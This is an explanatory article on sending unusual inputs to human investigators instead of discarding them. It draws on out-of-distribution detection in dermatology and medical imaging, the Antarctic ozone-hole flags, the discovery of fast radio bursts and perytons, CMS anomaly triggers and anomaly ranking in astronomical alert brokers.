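# Escalating anomalous inputs to human investigators instead of rejecting them

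## What can a system do with an input its model does not recognise?

Escalation is the practice of sending an anomalous input to a person who investigates why it is unusual and whether others like it exist. An input is anomalous if it differs markedly from the data the system was built on, whatever the cause. A machine-learning model learns from a fixed set of examples, and after deployment it eventually receives an input unlike any of them. Most systems discard such an input or decline to answer. Escalation allows for the possibility that the input is a discovery, since the first patient with a new disease or the first observation of a new kind of star can look much like bad data to a system built on older examples.

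The practice draws on two older lines of research. The first, on the reject option (a model's ability to withhold an answer), dates back to 1970. The second, on out-of-distribution detection, grew quickly after 2016 and tries to identify inputs from a different source or population than the training data. Both mostly leave out what happens after the model withholds an answer or passes the case to an expert.

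### Four responses to one photograph

Skin disease is a convenient example because a few conditions are very common and hundreds are rare. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, used 14,427 cases that medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii had photographed with ordinary digital cameras. Twenty-six conditions had at least 100 cases each, enough to train on, and together they made up about 80% of cases. The remaining cases, roughly 20%, were spread across 199 rarer conditions, some with only a single case.

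Suppose that a classifier trained only on the 26 common conditions receives a photograph of a rash that is none of them.

The system can answer anyway, which is the default because an ordinary classifier always names the known condition that scores highest. The patient gets a wrong diagnosis and perhaps the wrong cream. The record then lists, for example, eczema, so a later search for unusual rashes will miss the case. Newer models that write free text could decline to answer, but often do not. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test of MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads both images and text, on 200 skin images with the lesion masked out. When asked directly for a diagnosis, the model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the image first, it abstained in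 72%.

The second response is abstention, in which the model gives no answer and the system need not do anything more. This spares the patient a false label but leaves them no closer to a diagnosis. The model also gives no answer for the next patient with the same rash, and if the software discards rejected images, it discards the evidence that there were two such patients.

Under deferral, the model passes the decision to a person, who decides that case. Our patient now sees a dermatologist, which is probably the best available outcome for them. Later patients benefit only if the dermatologist happens to remember the rash, or writes it up. (Researchers can also train a model to choose when to defer, a method that belongs with clinical AI further on.)

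Escalation sends the photograph to an investigator, whose job is to find out why the system scored it as unusual and whether other clinics have sent similar ones. If an expert confirms that the rash belongs to a new class, the photograph can become the first training example of that class. This work mostly helps later patients. Today's patient still needs a diagnosis, so a sensible system would both defer and escalate the case. Escalation also takes up investigators' time, much of which will go to photographs that look unusual for mundane reasons, such as a smudged lens.

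Published work on detection rarely discusses the fourth response. Guha Roy and Ren (2022) write in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that successful detection allows a system to abstain or defer to a human expert. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks, similarly mention flagging a prediction, discarding it or referring it for human review.

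### Chow's rule

The standard rule for withholding an answer comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one and c for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, while rejecting always has a penalty of c. The classifier should therefore answer only if p is at least 1 − c. With c at 0.1, this threshold is 0.9. A clinic where a rejection has only minor consequences might set c at 0.01, which raises the threshold to 0.99.

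The rule is optimal when the probabilities are right and cover every possibility, but for our rash they don't cover every possibility. A classifier's last layer computes one number, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Whatever the photograph shows, the probabilities of the 26 known conditions add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A value of 0.97 for psoriasis is therefore the probability that the rash is psoriasis rather than one of the other 25 conditions, assuming it is one of the 26.

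A classifier can also assign high confidence to an input unlike anything it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an airplane. Training rewarded the classifier only for learning features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has some of the features it associates with dogs, the classifier will confidently label it a dog, even if the airplane looks little like a dog overall.

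Gutbrod and colleagues found the same problem in a medical setting. They trained a classifier to name surgical instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations, then showed it robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average probability was 79% for familiar images and 94% for unfamiliar ones. A system that accepted only labels with a probability of at least 90% would therefore accept a label at the unfamiliar images' average and reject one at the familiar images' average.

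One repair is to make the penalty for abstaining depend on whether the input is novel. Guha Roy and Ren score their dermatology system with a penalty of 1 for any wrong answer, including any answer at all to a condition outside the known set. The penalty for abstaining is 0.5 if the condition was known and 0 if it was not. Let q be the probability that the photograph shows none of the known conditions, and let p now be the probability of the most likely known condition, where q and the probabilities of all the known conditions add up to 1. The expected penalty is 1 − p for answering and 0.5 × (1 − q) for abstaining, so the system should answer when p is at least (1 + q)/2. If q is 0, the threshold is 0.5. If q is 0.3, the top condition needs 0.65 of the 0.7 that remains for all known conditions together. This rule requires an estimate of q, which an ordinary classifier does not supply.

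### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons a model may be at risk of error, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs that fall between known classes. For example, a model might assign 0.5 each to eczema and psoriasis for a photograph that could show either. Chow's rule handles such cases well. More training data may not help, either because the two conditions overlap in photographs or because the model is too simple to draw the boundary between them. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike anything in the training set for the model's output to mean much.

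Whether an input is ambiguous or novel affects who should receive it. A dermatologist can settle an ambiguous rash with a biopsy, and only a novel one needs an investigator to look for a pattern. Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty mix the two. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs contain objects from several classes and so have more than one right label. They measured how well common scores separate these ambiguous but familiar photographs from photographs of unseen classes, using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. The scores reached about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An escalation queue based on such a score would fill up with hard cases of known diseases.

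### How a detector scores novelty

A detector reduces each input to an anomaly score, a number saying how unusual the input looks. A widely used one is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for softmax probability. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum runs over all known classes. Higher energy means a more unusual input.

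A classifier with three conditions might produce logits of 11, 4 and 3 for one photograph and 7, 0 and −1 for another. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both photographs get the same top probability, 0.999. Their energies differ, at about −11 and −7, because the energy score also depends on the overall size of the logits. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, in which a classifier of everyday objects and animals was given a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Under Chow's rule with c at 0.1, the classifier would have answered both.

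The size of the logits is informative because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training examples. It does not directly raise energy elsewhere unless the designers add examples of outliers, so a strange input can still have low energy.

The designers set a threshold by running the detector on ordinary photographs kept out of training, sorting the energy scores, and choosing a cutoff such as the 99th percentile. The system then flags any input that scores above it. The designers don't need examples of novel conditions to set the threshold, and for a new disease they would have none.

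Three numbers describe how such a detector performs:

- The detection rate is the share of truly novel inputs that it flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags, here 1% by construction, for as long as ordinary photographs stay like those that set the threshold.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real cases of interest.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show conditions the model has not seen, and a detector flags 40% of these and 1% of the ordinary photographs. It flags 40 novel photographs and 99 ordinary ones, so its precision is 40 out of 139, or 29%. Precision would be lower if novel cases were rarer. Research papers mostly fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and report the share of novel inputs missed. They often call that share the false positive rate, because they count ordinary inputs as the positives.

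On that measure, the energy score looked like a large improvement in 2020. It cut the average share of novel inputs missed across six test sets from 51% to 33%. But the test was easy, because the novel inputs were things like textures, indoor scenes and house numbers.

The Google dermatology study set a harder task, detecting unseen skin conditions among seen ones, and took a different approach to the missing q. Guha Roy and colleagues used 68 of the rare conditions as training examples of outliers and tested on 65 others that were absent from the training data. Earlier methods had put all training outliers into one "reject" class. The Google team gave each rare condition its own output and added a second term to the training objective for the coarser distinction between common and rare. The anomaly score is the sum of the probabilities on all the rare outputs, so an unseen condition can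 score high without resembling any one of the 68 if the model assigns a little probability to many of them.

This raised the AUROC to 79.4%, against 75.6% for the single reject class and 72.1% for plain softmax probability. A weight of 0.1 on the coarse term gave the best result. At a weight of 1, the AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy on the common conditions dropped from 74% to 50.5%. Dermatologists had already named all 199 rare conditions, so the study measured how well a model detects diseases that are new to it. The study did not test whether a model would detect a disease new to medicine, though the detector's problem is much the same.

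### Detection in 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes a method trained on 40 categories of skin disease and tested on 158 others. It outperformed every rival method tested, with an AUROC of 73.3%, but still missed 74% of the unseen conditions at a 5% false-alarm rate. The result can't be compared directly with Google's figure because the data differ. If the same miss rate applied to the rash in our example, the system would have about a one in four chance of flagging it, and a lower chance at the stricter 99th-percentile threshold.

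The energy score has performed poorly on medical images. On three benchmarks from Gutbrod and colleagues, covering tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans, its average AUROC on the harder kind of novel input was 48.8%, no better than guessing. The best of the 24 detectors reached 96.1%, but largely by picking up changes of equipment. That detector's performance fell sharply on tissue slides that came from the same scanner and institution and differed mainly in cell type, which is the kind of difference that matters for catching a new disease.

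Detection is also unreliable on general photographs. Li and colleagues found that softmax, energy and related scores missed over 60% of unseen inputs on average across 14 models, and that the miss rate fell only slowly as models grew larger. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 photographs that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that earlier annotators had filed under one of them. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of these photographs at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the best conventionally trained classifier missed 64%. For models that match images to written labels, *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that close agreement between an image and a known label is enough for classification but not for reliable detection.

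Some published detection results are also inflated, because researchers often tune a detector on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) held out the whole dataset instead. For one detector fitted directly to a model's internal features, the AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100, a smaller benchmark where a simple score with no tuning reached 80.8%. The detector had learned to recognise the particular dataset. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set did not cause this problem. An emerging disease provides no sample to tune on, so the lower figures are the better basis for planning.

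### What a flag can mean

A flag can have several causes. The photograph may contain an artefact, such as pen marks on the skin or an error introduced by a faulty sensor, data processing or data entry. It may show a rare condition that is known to medicine but missing from the training set, or it may show something new. Someone may also have altered it to mislead the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues list unseen situations, deliberate deception and broken sensors among the sources of novel inputs, along with drift, the gradual change of the data over time. All of these can produce an energy of −7, so the cause cannot be identified from that number alone.

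The score does not even track how odd a picture looks to a person. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on a skin-lesion classifier, using photographs with ink marks or colour charts, which its training images lacked. Most detectors did worse on black or green marks, which one would expect to stand out most against reddish lesions. Detectors that measure distance in the model's internal features lost about 7 points of AUROC on average when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's. This is probably because colour varies a great deal among the training images, and many of these detectors discount differences along directions in which those images vary a lot. Purple ink, one of the overlooked marks, cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 points.

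Telling the causes apart takes other evidence and, for now, human reviewers. To build their test set, for example, Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 photographs that earlier reviewers had marked as uncertain or as belonging to no known class. Two annotators examined each one using a description from an AI model, a reverse image search and comparisons with similar known classes, and a third joined them on disputed cases. A quarter of the photographs showed something outside the known classes, 37% showed a known class after all, and the annotators could not settle on a label for the remaining 38%.

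## Have automatic filters hidden real discoveries?

The best-known story of a filter hiding a discovery is about the ozone hole over Antarctica. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring Antarctic ozone from satellites since 1970 but had not published any report of such a fall. According to the popular explanation, NASA's software had discarded the low readings as errors, and its scientists found the hole only when they rechecked their data after the British paper came out.

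In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim describes hearing this story at conferences and finding nobody who could give a source. He eventually asked NASA. Richard McPeters, the head of its ozone processing team, replied that the story went back to a television interview in which a colleague not directly involved in processing the ozone data at the time had given a wrong answer. The software had flagged the low readings but deleted none of them.

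### How NASA handled the low readings

The satellite instruments measured ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere, and software calculated the amount of ozone from it. The calculation is unstable unless it starts from realistic assumptions about how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that NASA's algorithm used 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). One DU is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. The algorithm could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them. McPeters writes in the letter that the lower cutoff was 180 DU and that nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The mapping instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors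 spoiled a small fraction of them, so some check was reasonable.

Processing ran nearly nine months behind because computers were slow and there was no digital link to carry the data. The team didn't process the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (July, according to McPeters's letter), when the number of "ozone too low" flags jumped. Staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days, according to Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data.

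The team first suspected the satellite, which had a design life of one year and was in its sixth. After ruling out a malfunction, they looked for a measurement from the ground. The only Antarctic ground readings then available to them came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later retracted the figures. Halley Bay had correct readings, but its data did not go to the international archive that NASA used. NASA therefore had no valid comparison until October 1984, when the South Pole station sent its new readings directly and they agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague, held in August 1985, three months after the British paper came out.

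The flag itself caused only a trivial part of the 22-month delay between the measurements and the conference. The processing backlog took about eight months, the wait for good ground data took four, and the wait between abstract and conference took another eight.

A letter might have shortened the wait. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 DU at Halley Bay and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets, but the satellite instruments belonged to the Goddard centre in Maryland. A manager at Wallops forwarded the letter to a colleague there who worked on ozone, and no record exists of anyone contacting Goddard. Goddard could not have answered at the time, since it had not yet processed that month's data. But if the letter had been on file there, the team would have known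 in June 1984 that a second Antarctic station also had low readings. Shanklin recalls asking a separate NASA satellite group as well and getting no reply, in a comment under a blog post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

Even a correctly addressed letter might not have caused alarm, because satellites had recorded values near 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970. The decline from year to year was more surprising, and Shanklin recognised it after plotting the springtime minimum over the station's long record.

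Farman remembered NASA's part less kindly. In an oral-history interview that a reader quotes under Schmidt's post, he said the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters, unlike Farman, worked at NASA, but they also had a reputation to defend. The Prague abstract supports them on the main point, because the team submitted it five months before the British paper appeared. Only their own account supports the claim that staff noticed the flags within hours.

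Schmidt blames the delay on "poor communications and siloed researchers", which fits the evidence better than the popular story does. The flag brought the readings to the team's attention but could not confirm that they were real. The team needed a correct measurement from another instrument to do that, and the people who had one needed a way to contact the team.

### Flagging and deleting

A scientist who sees only the cleaned data can't tell flagged readings from deleted ones, because both are missing from the map. But flagged readings can still be examined if someone later has a reason to look again. NASA's team still had the original ultraviolet measurements, so it could calculate the low ozone values by extending the algorithm downwards, extrapolating from the profiles at 200 and 250 DU. The team used these values to map the hole as it stood on 1 October 1983. Later maps, made with proper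 low-ozone profiles, show that the errors in this map were not large.

If the software had deleted the readings, nobody could have made that map. NASA would still have found the hole eventually, since it came back each spring. An event that happens once offers no second chance, which makes the case for keeping rejected data stronger when the anomaly may not recur. (Retention rules for deployed models come up later, with the choice between rejecting, deferring and escalating.)

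Many filters leave a value out of an analysis while the original recording stays in an archive. Astronomers found the first reported fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second, partly thanks to such an archive.

### The first fast radio burst

A burst of radio waves reached the Parkes radio telescope in Australia on 24 July 2001. Astronomers searched the recording for pulsars, which send out regular pulses, but not for single flashes. Several years later an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, went through plots from the archived survey by eye. Most signals were interference, known pulsars or too faint to judge. The burst was none of these, and Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007) reported it in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*.

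The main evidence that the burst came from far away was its dispersion. Free electrons in space slow radio waves, and they slow low frequencies more than high ones, so a distant burst sweeps downwards in frequency as it arrives. The delay between the top and bottom of the telescope's frequency band is

Δt = 4.15 ms × (1/f_low² − 1/f_high²) × DM,

with frequencies in gigahertz. DM, the dispersion measure, counts the electrons along the path. For this burst it was 375, in the usual units, which gives a delay of about 355 ms across a band from 1.23 to 1.52 GHz. Our own galaxy accounts for only about 25 of the 375 in that direction, so the source seemed to lie far outside it.

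An automatic filter had removed the strongest trace of the burst. Before the search, software added up the signal across all frequencies for each millisecond and dropped any sample whose total was far from the expected value, which removed about 5% of the data. The receiver had 13 beams, each pointing at a slightly different patch of sky. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that the burst was bright enough to saturate one beam, and that the software wrongly flagged it there as interference. The search succeeded because neighbouring beams had picked up the burst more faintly. The astronomers then went back to the saturated beam and found it there too. With a single-beam receiver, the same filter could have hidden the discovery.

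### Perytons and the microwave oven

The opposite mistake, taking local interference for a discovery, soon looked just as likely. The burst did not repeat in 90 hours of further observation. It was also about 100 times brighter than the detection threshold, which suggested that fainter bursts should be common, but other surveys found none.

Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues (2010), in *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*, searched 1,078 hours of older Parkes recordings and found 16 pulses that swept downwards in frequency much as the 2007 burst had. Their delays clustered around 360 ms, close to that burst's 355 ms. But these pulses appeared in all 13 beams at once, which a signal from a single point in the sky could not do, and they all arrived in daylight. Some also departed from the smooth curve that dispersion produces. The team named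 the pulses perytons but could not say whether the 2007 burst was also a peryton.

Pulsar searches routinely remove signals that appear in many beams, because such signals are usually local. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues suggested that this might be one reason no other observatory had reported perytons, and they credited their discovery mainly to human inspection. A multi-beam filter would have correctly rejected every peryton as a pulsar candidate, but it would also have removed the evidence that something on Earth could imitate a distant burst.

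Inspection did not reveal the cause at first. The team calculated from patterns in the signal that the source was more than 4 km from the telescope, and argued that this made faulty equipment on site unlikely. The source turned out to be about 100 m from the dish.

In December 2014 the Parkes observatory installed a monitor that recorded interference over a much wider range of frequencies than its telescope did. The following month the telescope picked up three perytons in a week, and each time the monitor recorded a signal between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, a band that includes the frequency microwave ovens use. In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) report heating mugs of water in the site's ovens and letting each oven finish its cycle. The first round of tests produced one peryton, possibly from a different oven in use at the time,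 and the second produced none. On 17 March they stopped the staff kitchen's oven by opening its door, and the telescope recorded three perytons at exactly the moments when the door opened. The part that generates the microwaves gives off a brief burst as it shuts down, and an open door lets this escape. Opening the door produced a peryton in about half of the attempts.

Now that the mechanism was known, Petroff and colleagues could rule out the ovens as the source of the 2007 burst. When the burst arrived, at 5:50 in the morning, the dish blocked the line of sight from the kitchen oven to the receiver. Another oven, in the visitors' centre, had a clear line of sight, but its perytons had dispersion measures of around 200, and the centre was closed at that hour.

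Most of the doubt had lifted by then. In 2013 Dan Thornton and colleagues had reported four more bursts, recorded at Parkes with better equipment, whose sweeps closely matched the dispersion law. *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources, all recorded by a single Canadian telescope between 2018 and 2023. Astronomers had doubted a real and common phenomenon for several years, partly because a kitchen appliance could produce similar signals. Today's telescopes send out far more alerts than anyone can inspect in this way, so astronomers have had to build filters that preserve the rare ones.

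### Collisions that leave no record

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN cannot rely on an archive in this way. It collides protons about 40 million times a second, and CMS, one of its large detectors, has nearly 100 million channels. CMS can store around 1,000 collisions a second for detailed analysis, or one in 40,000, according to Gandrakota (2024) in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*. Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics*, call the older approach of recording everything technically and economically infeasible.

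A system called a trigger decides which collisions to keep. Its first stage, Level-1, runs on custom electronics and keeps about 100,000 collisions a second. It discards the other 99.75% within 3.8 microseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Software on a computer farm then reduces the number kept to about 1,000 a second. In *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, Vami (2026) writes, "An event [the record of one collision] rejected online can never be recovered".

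Level-1 normally relies on 141 purpose-built rules, which select collisions with patterns that physicists have reason to expect. If an unknown particle decayed in a way that matched none of them, CMS would keep no trace of it. Random sampling wouldn't favor expected patterns, but it would capture rare particles very slowly. Suppose such a particle appears once in a billion collisions, or every 25 seconds. If CMS chose its 1,000 events a second at random, it would keep one containing the particle about every 12 days of running.

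CMS has therefore added two algorithms to Level-1, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that keep some collisions because they are unusual. Both are based on autoencoders, which are neural networks with an encoder that compresses the input to a short list of numbers and a decoder that approximately rebuilds the input from that list. The physicists trained both networks on randomly chosen collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, so the networks rebuild ordinary collisions well and unusual ones badly. The size of the rebuilding error can then serve as an anomaly score.

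AXOL1TL works from a summary of the collision: up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, four muons, and a measure of missing energy. To save space on the chip, the version used in 2024 ran only the encoder. For each of eight compressed features the encoder gives an average value, μ, which training pushes towards zero. The anomaly score was

μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²,

so a collision scored highly if its features were far from zero. CICADA works from rawer data, an 18-by-14 grid of energy deposits, before other electronics have turned these into particles and jets. This means it can pick up oddities that the summary leaves out. Its full autoencoder is too large for the trigger, so a smaller network, trained to predict the larger one's error, does the scoring. The algorithms take 50 to 80 billionths of a second to score a collision.

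The physicists set five thresholds for each algorithm, from very loose to very tight, to control how much it keeps. In the 2024 running that Gandrakota describes, the experiment stored minimal information about events above AXOL1TL's middle threshold and sent those above the tightest one on to full reconstruction. Storing a reduced record is a useful compromise when a system can't store every unusual input in full.

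The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 rule would have recorded. The other 80% or so would have passed Level-1 anyway, partly because the scores are biased towards busy, high-energy collisions that the ordinary rules already select. According to Vami, the extra events make up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate, or fewer than about 1,000 a second.

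The algorithms respond to rarity. Among the events AXOL1TL selected, pairs of muons show clear peaks from two known particles, the J/ψ and the rarer, heavier Z boson, although the algorithm had no prior information about either. The Z is more strongly enriched. Changes in the beam or the detector also shift the scores, so physicists have to monitor the algorithms continuously and retrain them periodically.

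CMS has since changed the score. Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, uses the squared rebuilding error itself. For most types of hypothetical particle simulated, it caught more events than the fourth version did at the same total rate. ATLAS, the collider's other large general-purpose detector, has deployed its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, more cautiously. GELATO accepts one event a second at the first stage and one every ten seconds at the second, well below its targets of 500 and 10 a second.

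None of this has yet revealed a new particle. An older CMS search applied five anomaly-detection methods to collisions from 2016 to 2018 that ordinary triggers had saved. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, well short of the five required for a discovery. In a more encouraging test, one of the methods picked out a known particle, the top quark, without using labels. From the unusual events alone, physicists could determine its mass of about 173 GeV and its decay into three jets within a single larger jet. In simulations, all five methods were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for a particular particle.

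Physicists have not yet done that kind of analysis on the 740 million extra events from 2024. Although a doctor can learn something from one strange rash, a single strange collision proves almost nothing, because quantum processes are random and ordinary physics occasionally produces odd results. Physicists will have to look for an excess of strange events across the whole collection.

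## How do astronomers find rare events among millions of alerts?

Unlike a single odd collision, a single odd star can justify a night on a large telescope. Astronomers have to find it quickly, because many of the events they look for last only days or weeks. Once an exploding star has faded, they can no longer identify it by taking its spectrum, which measures its light at each wavelength. Large sky surveys therefore automatically send out an alert, a record of the change, whenever they detect something brightening, fading or moving.

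The largest stream of alerts comes from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which sent its first 800,000 on the night of 24 February 2026 and expects to reach seven million a night. Inspecting seven million alerts at ten seconds each would take about 2,400 people a full eight-hour shift.

Rubin Observatory's ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) officially began on 30 June 2026. It stopped for eleven nights in November while the camera's cooling system was repaired, and resumed on 26 November. According to the observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026), the software had by then processed 17 new images and found 23,301 good detections, or about 1,400 per image. At that rate, a full night of about 1,000 images would produce 1.4 million detections. This is only a rough guide to current volume because 17 images is a small sample and most of that week's exposures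 used a single near-infrared filter.

### From image to broker

The Rubin Observatory photographs a new patch of sky about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts a template, made by combining earlier images of the same patch taken through the same filter, leaving only the changes. Each change produces an alert within two minutes. The method works only where a template exists, and Rubin greatly extended its template coverage on 21 May 2026.

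Most published experience with anomalies in alerts comes from an older survey, the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) in California, which several teams used to prepare for Rubin. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) explains that ZTF sends an alert for every point in the subtracted image that stands out from the background by more than five standard deviations. Each alert contains small cutouts of the new image, the template and the difference, and the last 30 days of brightness measurements at that position.

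Many of these points are artefacts caused by things like faulty pixels, bad weather or poor subtraction. A classifier trained on labelled examples therefore gives each alert a real-bogus score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the detection is probably real. Fink, one of the services that receive the alerts, treats an alert as valid if it scores at least 0.55 and there are no bad pixels in the 5-by-5 pixel square around the source.

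Real events can be missed before anyone ranks them. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that the SNAD project, which looks for anomalies in ZTF's archived measurements, has found supernova candidates that the official alert stream missed.

The alerts go next to brokers, services that filter and classify them, add information from catalogues and pass smaller streams to scientists. Rubin has seven official brokers and two further services downstream. The volume of alerts is a problem for brokers too. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), from a meeting on short-lived cosmic events, puts Rubin's eventual output at up to ten million alerts a night, or 10 to 20 times ZTF's. An existing system called Kowalski can handle only about one million a night from a single survey, so developers have had to build faster replacements.

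Fink has processed more than 230 million ZTF alerts and classified over half of them. Its anomaly search ranks both classified and unclassified alerts, which gives experts a chance to catch wrong labels. For instance, they found that one automatic system had entered a probable supernova in a public database as a different kind of star, and that another system had made the reverse mistake.

### Isolation Forest

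Fink ranks alerts with Isolation Forest, a method Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. It works because random cuts through a dataset separate an unusual point from the rest sooner than an ordinary one.

Before the method can run, software has to turn each light curve (the record of an object's brightness over time) into a list of numbers called features. Fink uses 26, including the amplitude, mean and standard deviation of the brightness. The algorithm then builds a tree as follows:

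1. Take a random sample of objects.
2. Choose one feature at random, and a random cut between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Put the objects below the cut in one group and those above it in another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group until every object is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.

The algorithm builds many such trees, often 100, and averages the number of cuts each object needed.

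Suppose five stars have amplitudes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and amplitude is the only feature. The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 10. Two times in three, it falls between 4 and 10 and isolates the star at 10. The star at 3 has neighbours on both sides, so it always needs at least two cuts. Averaged over many random trees, the star at 10 needs 1.4 cuts and the star at 3 needs 3.4.

To make scores comparable between samples of different sizes, the method divides the average number of cuts, h, by a typical value for n objects:

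c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n.

The anomaly score is then 2^(−h/c). For five objects, c is 2.57, so the star at 10 scores 0.69 and the star at 3 scores 0.40. A higher score means a more unusual object. Fink's software reverses the scale, so the most unusual objects get the lowest scores.

The method needs no labels and runs quickly, but it can only find objects that are unusual in the features it receives. It would miss a star with an odd colour and an ordinary light curve if no feature measured colour. Fink's features do not measure colour because the software calculates them separately for ZTF's green and red filters. It runs one forest for each filter and keeps the more unusual of the two scores.

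What counts as ordinary also changes with the seasons and the telescope's schedule, so the team has rebuilt the forests several times. The latest version, in use since 11 December 2025, was trained on 841,200 alerts received between April and July of that year.

Every night Fink sends the ten highest-ranked candidates to experts through Slack and Telegram. Each message includes an image, the light curve, the real-bogus and anomaly scores, and the number of times the object has reached the top ten in the past 90 days. A fixed quota keeps the workload steady, unlike the fixed threshold described for skin photographs, but it makes an object's chance of reaching an expert depend on the other candidates that night.

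### Learning from experts' verdicts

Isolation Forest measures how unusual an object is, which is a weak indication of whether it would interest an astronomer. SNAD calls any statistically odd object an outlier and reserves the word "anomaly" for those of scientific interest. In one of its early searches, 68% of the outliers that experts inspected were bogus light curves.

Active Anomaly Discovery, which Shubhomoy Das and colleagues published in 2017, uses experts' verdicts to adjust the forest. The cuts in each tree stay the same. Every object ends up in one final group, or leaf, per tree, and its score is the sum of contributions from those leaves. At first the contributions depend only on depth, so leaves that took few cuts to reach add the most. An expert labels the top-ranked object anomalous or ordinary. The algorithm then changes the leaves' weights so that objects labelled anomalous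 score above a cutoff and those labelled ordinary score below it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original weights. It ranks the objects again, and the expert labels the new top one.

An expert's label for one object can change the ranking of many others. If the top-ranked object is an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars that regularly pass in front of each other, and an expert labels it ordinary, the algorithm reduces the weights of the leaves that gave it a high score. A second eclipsing binary that shares 50 of those leaves will also fall in the ranking, although nobody has looked at it, while a supernova that shares only three will hardly move.

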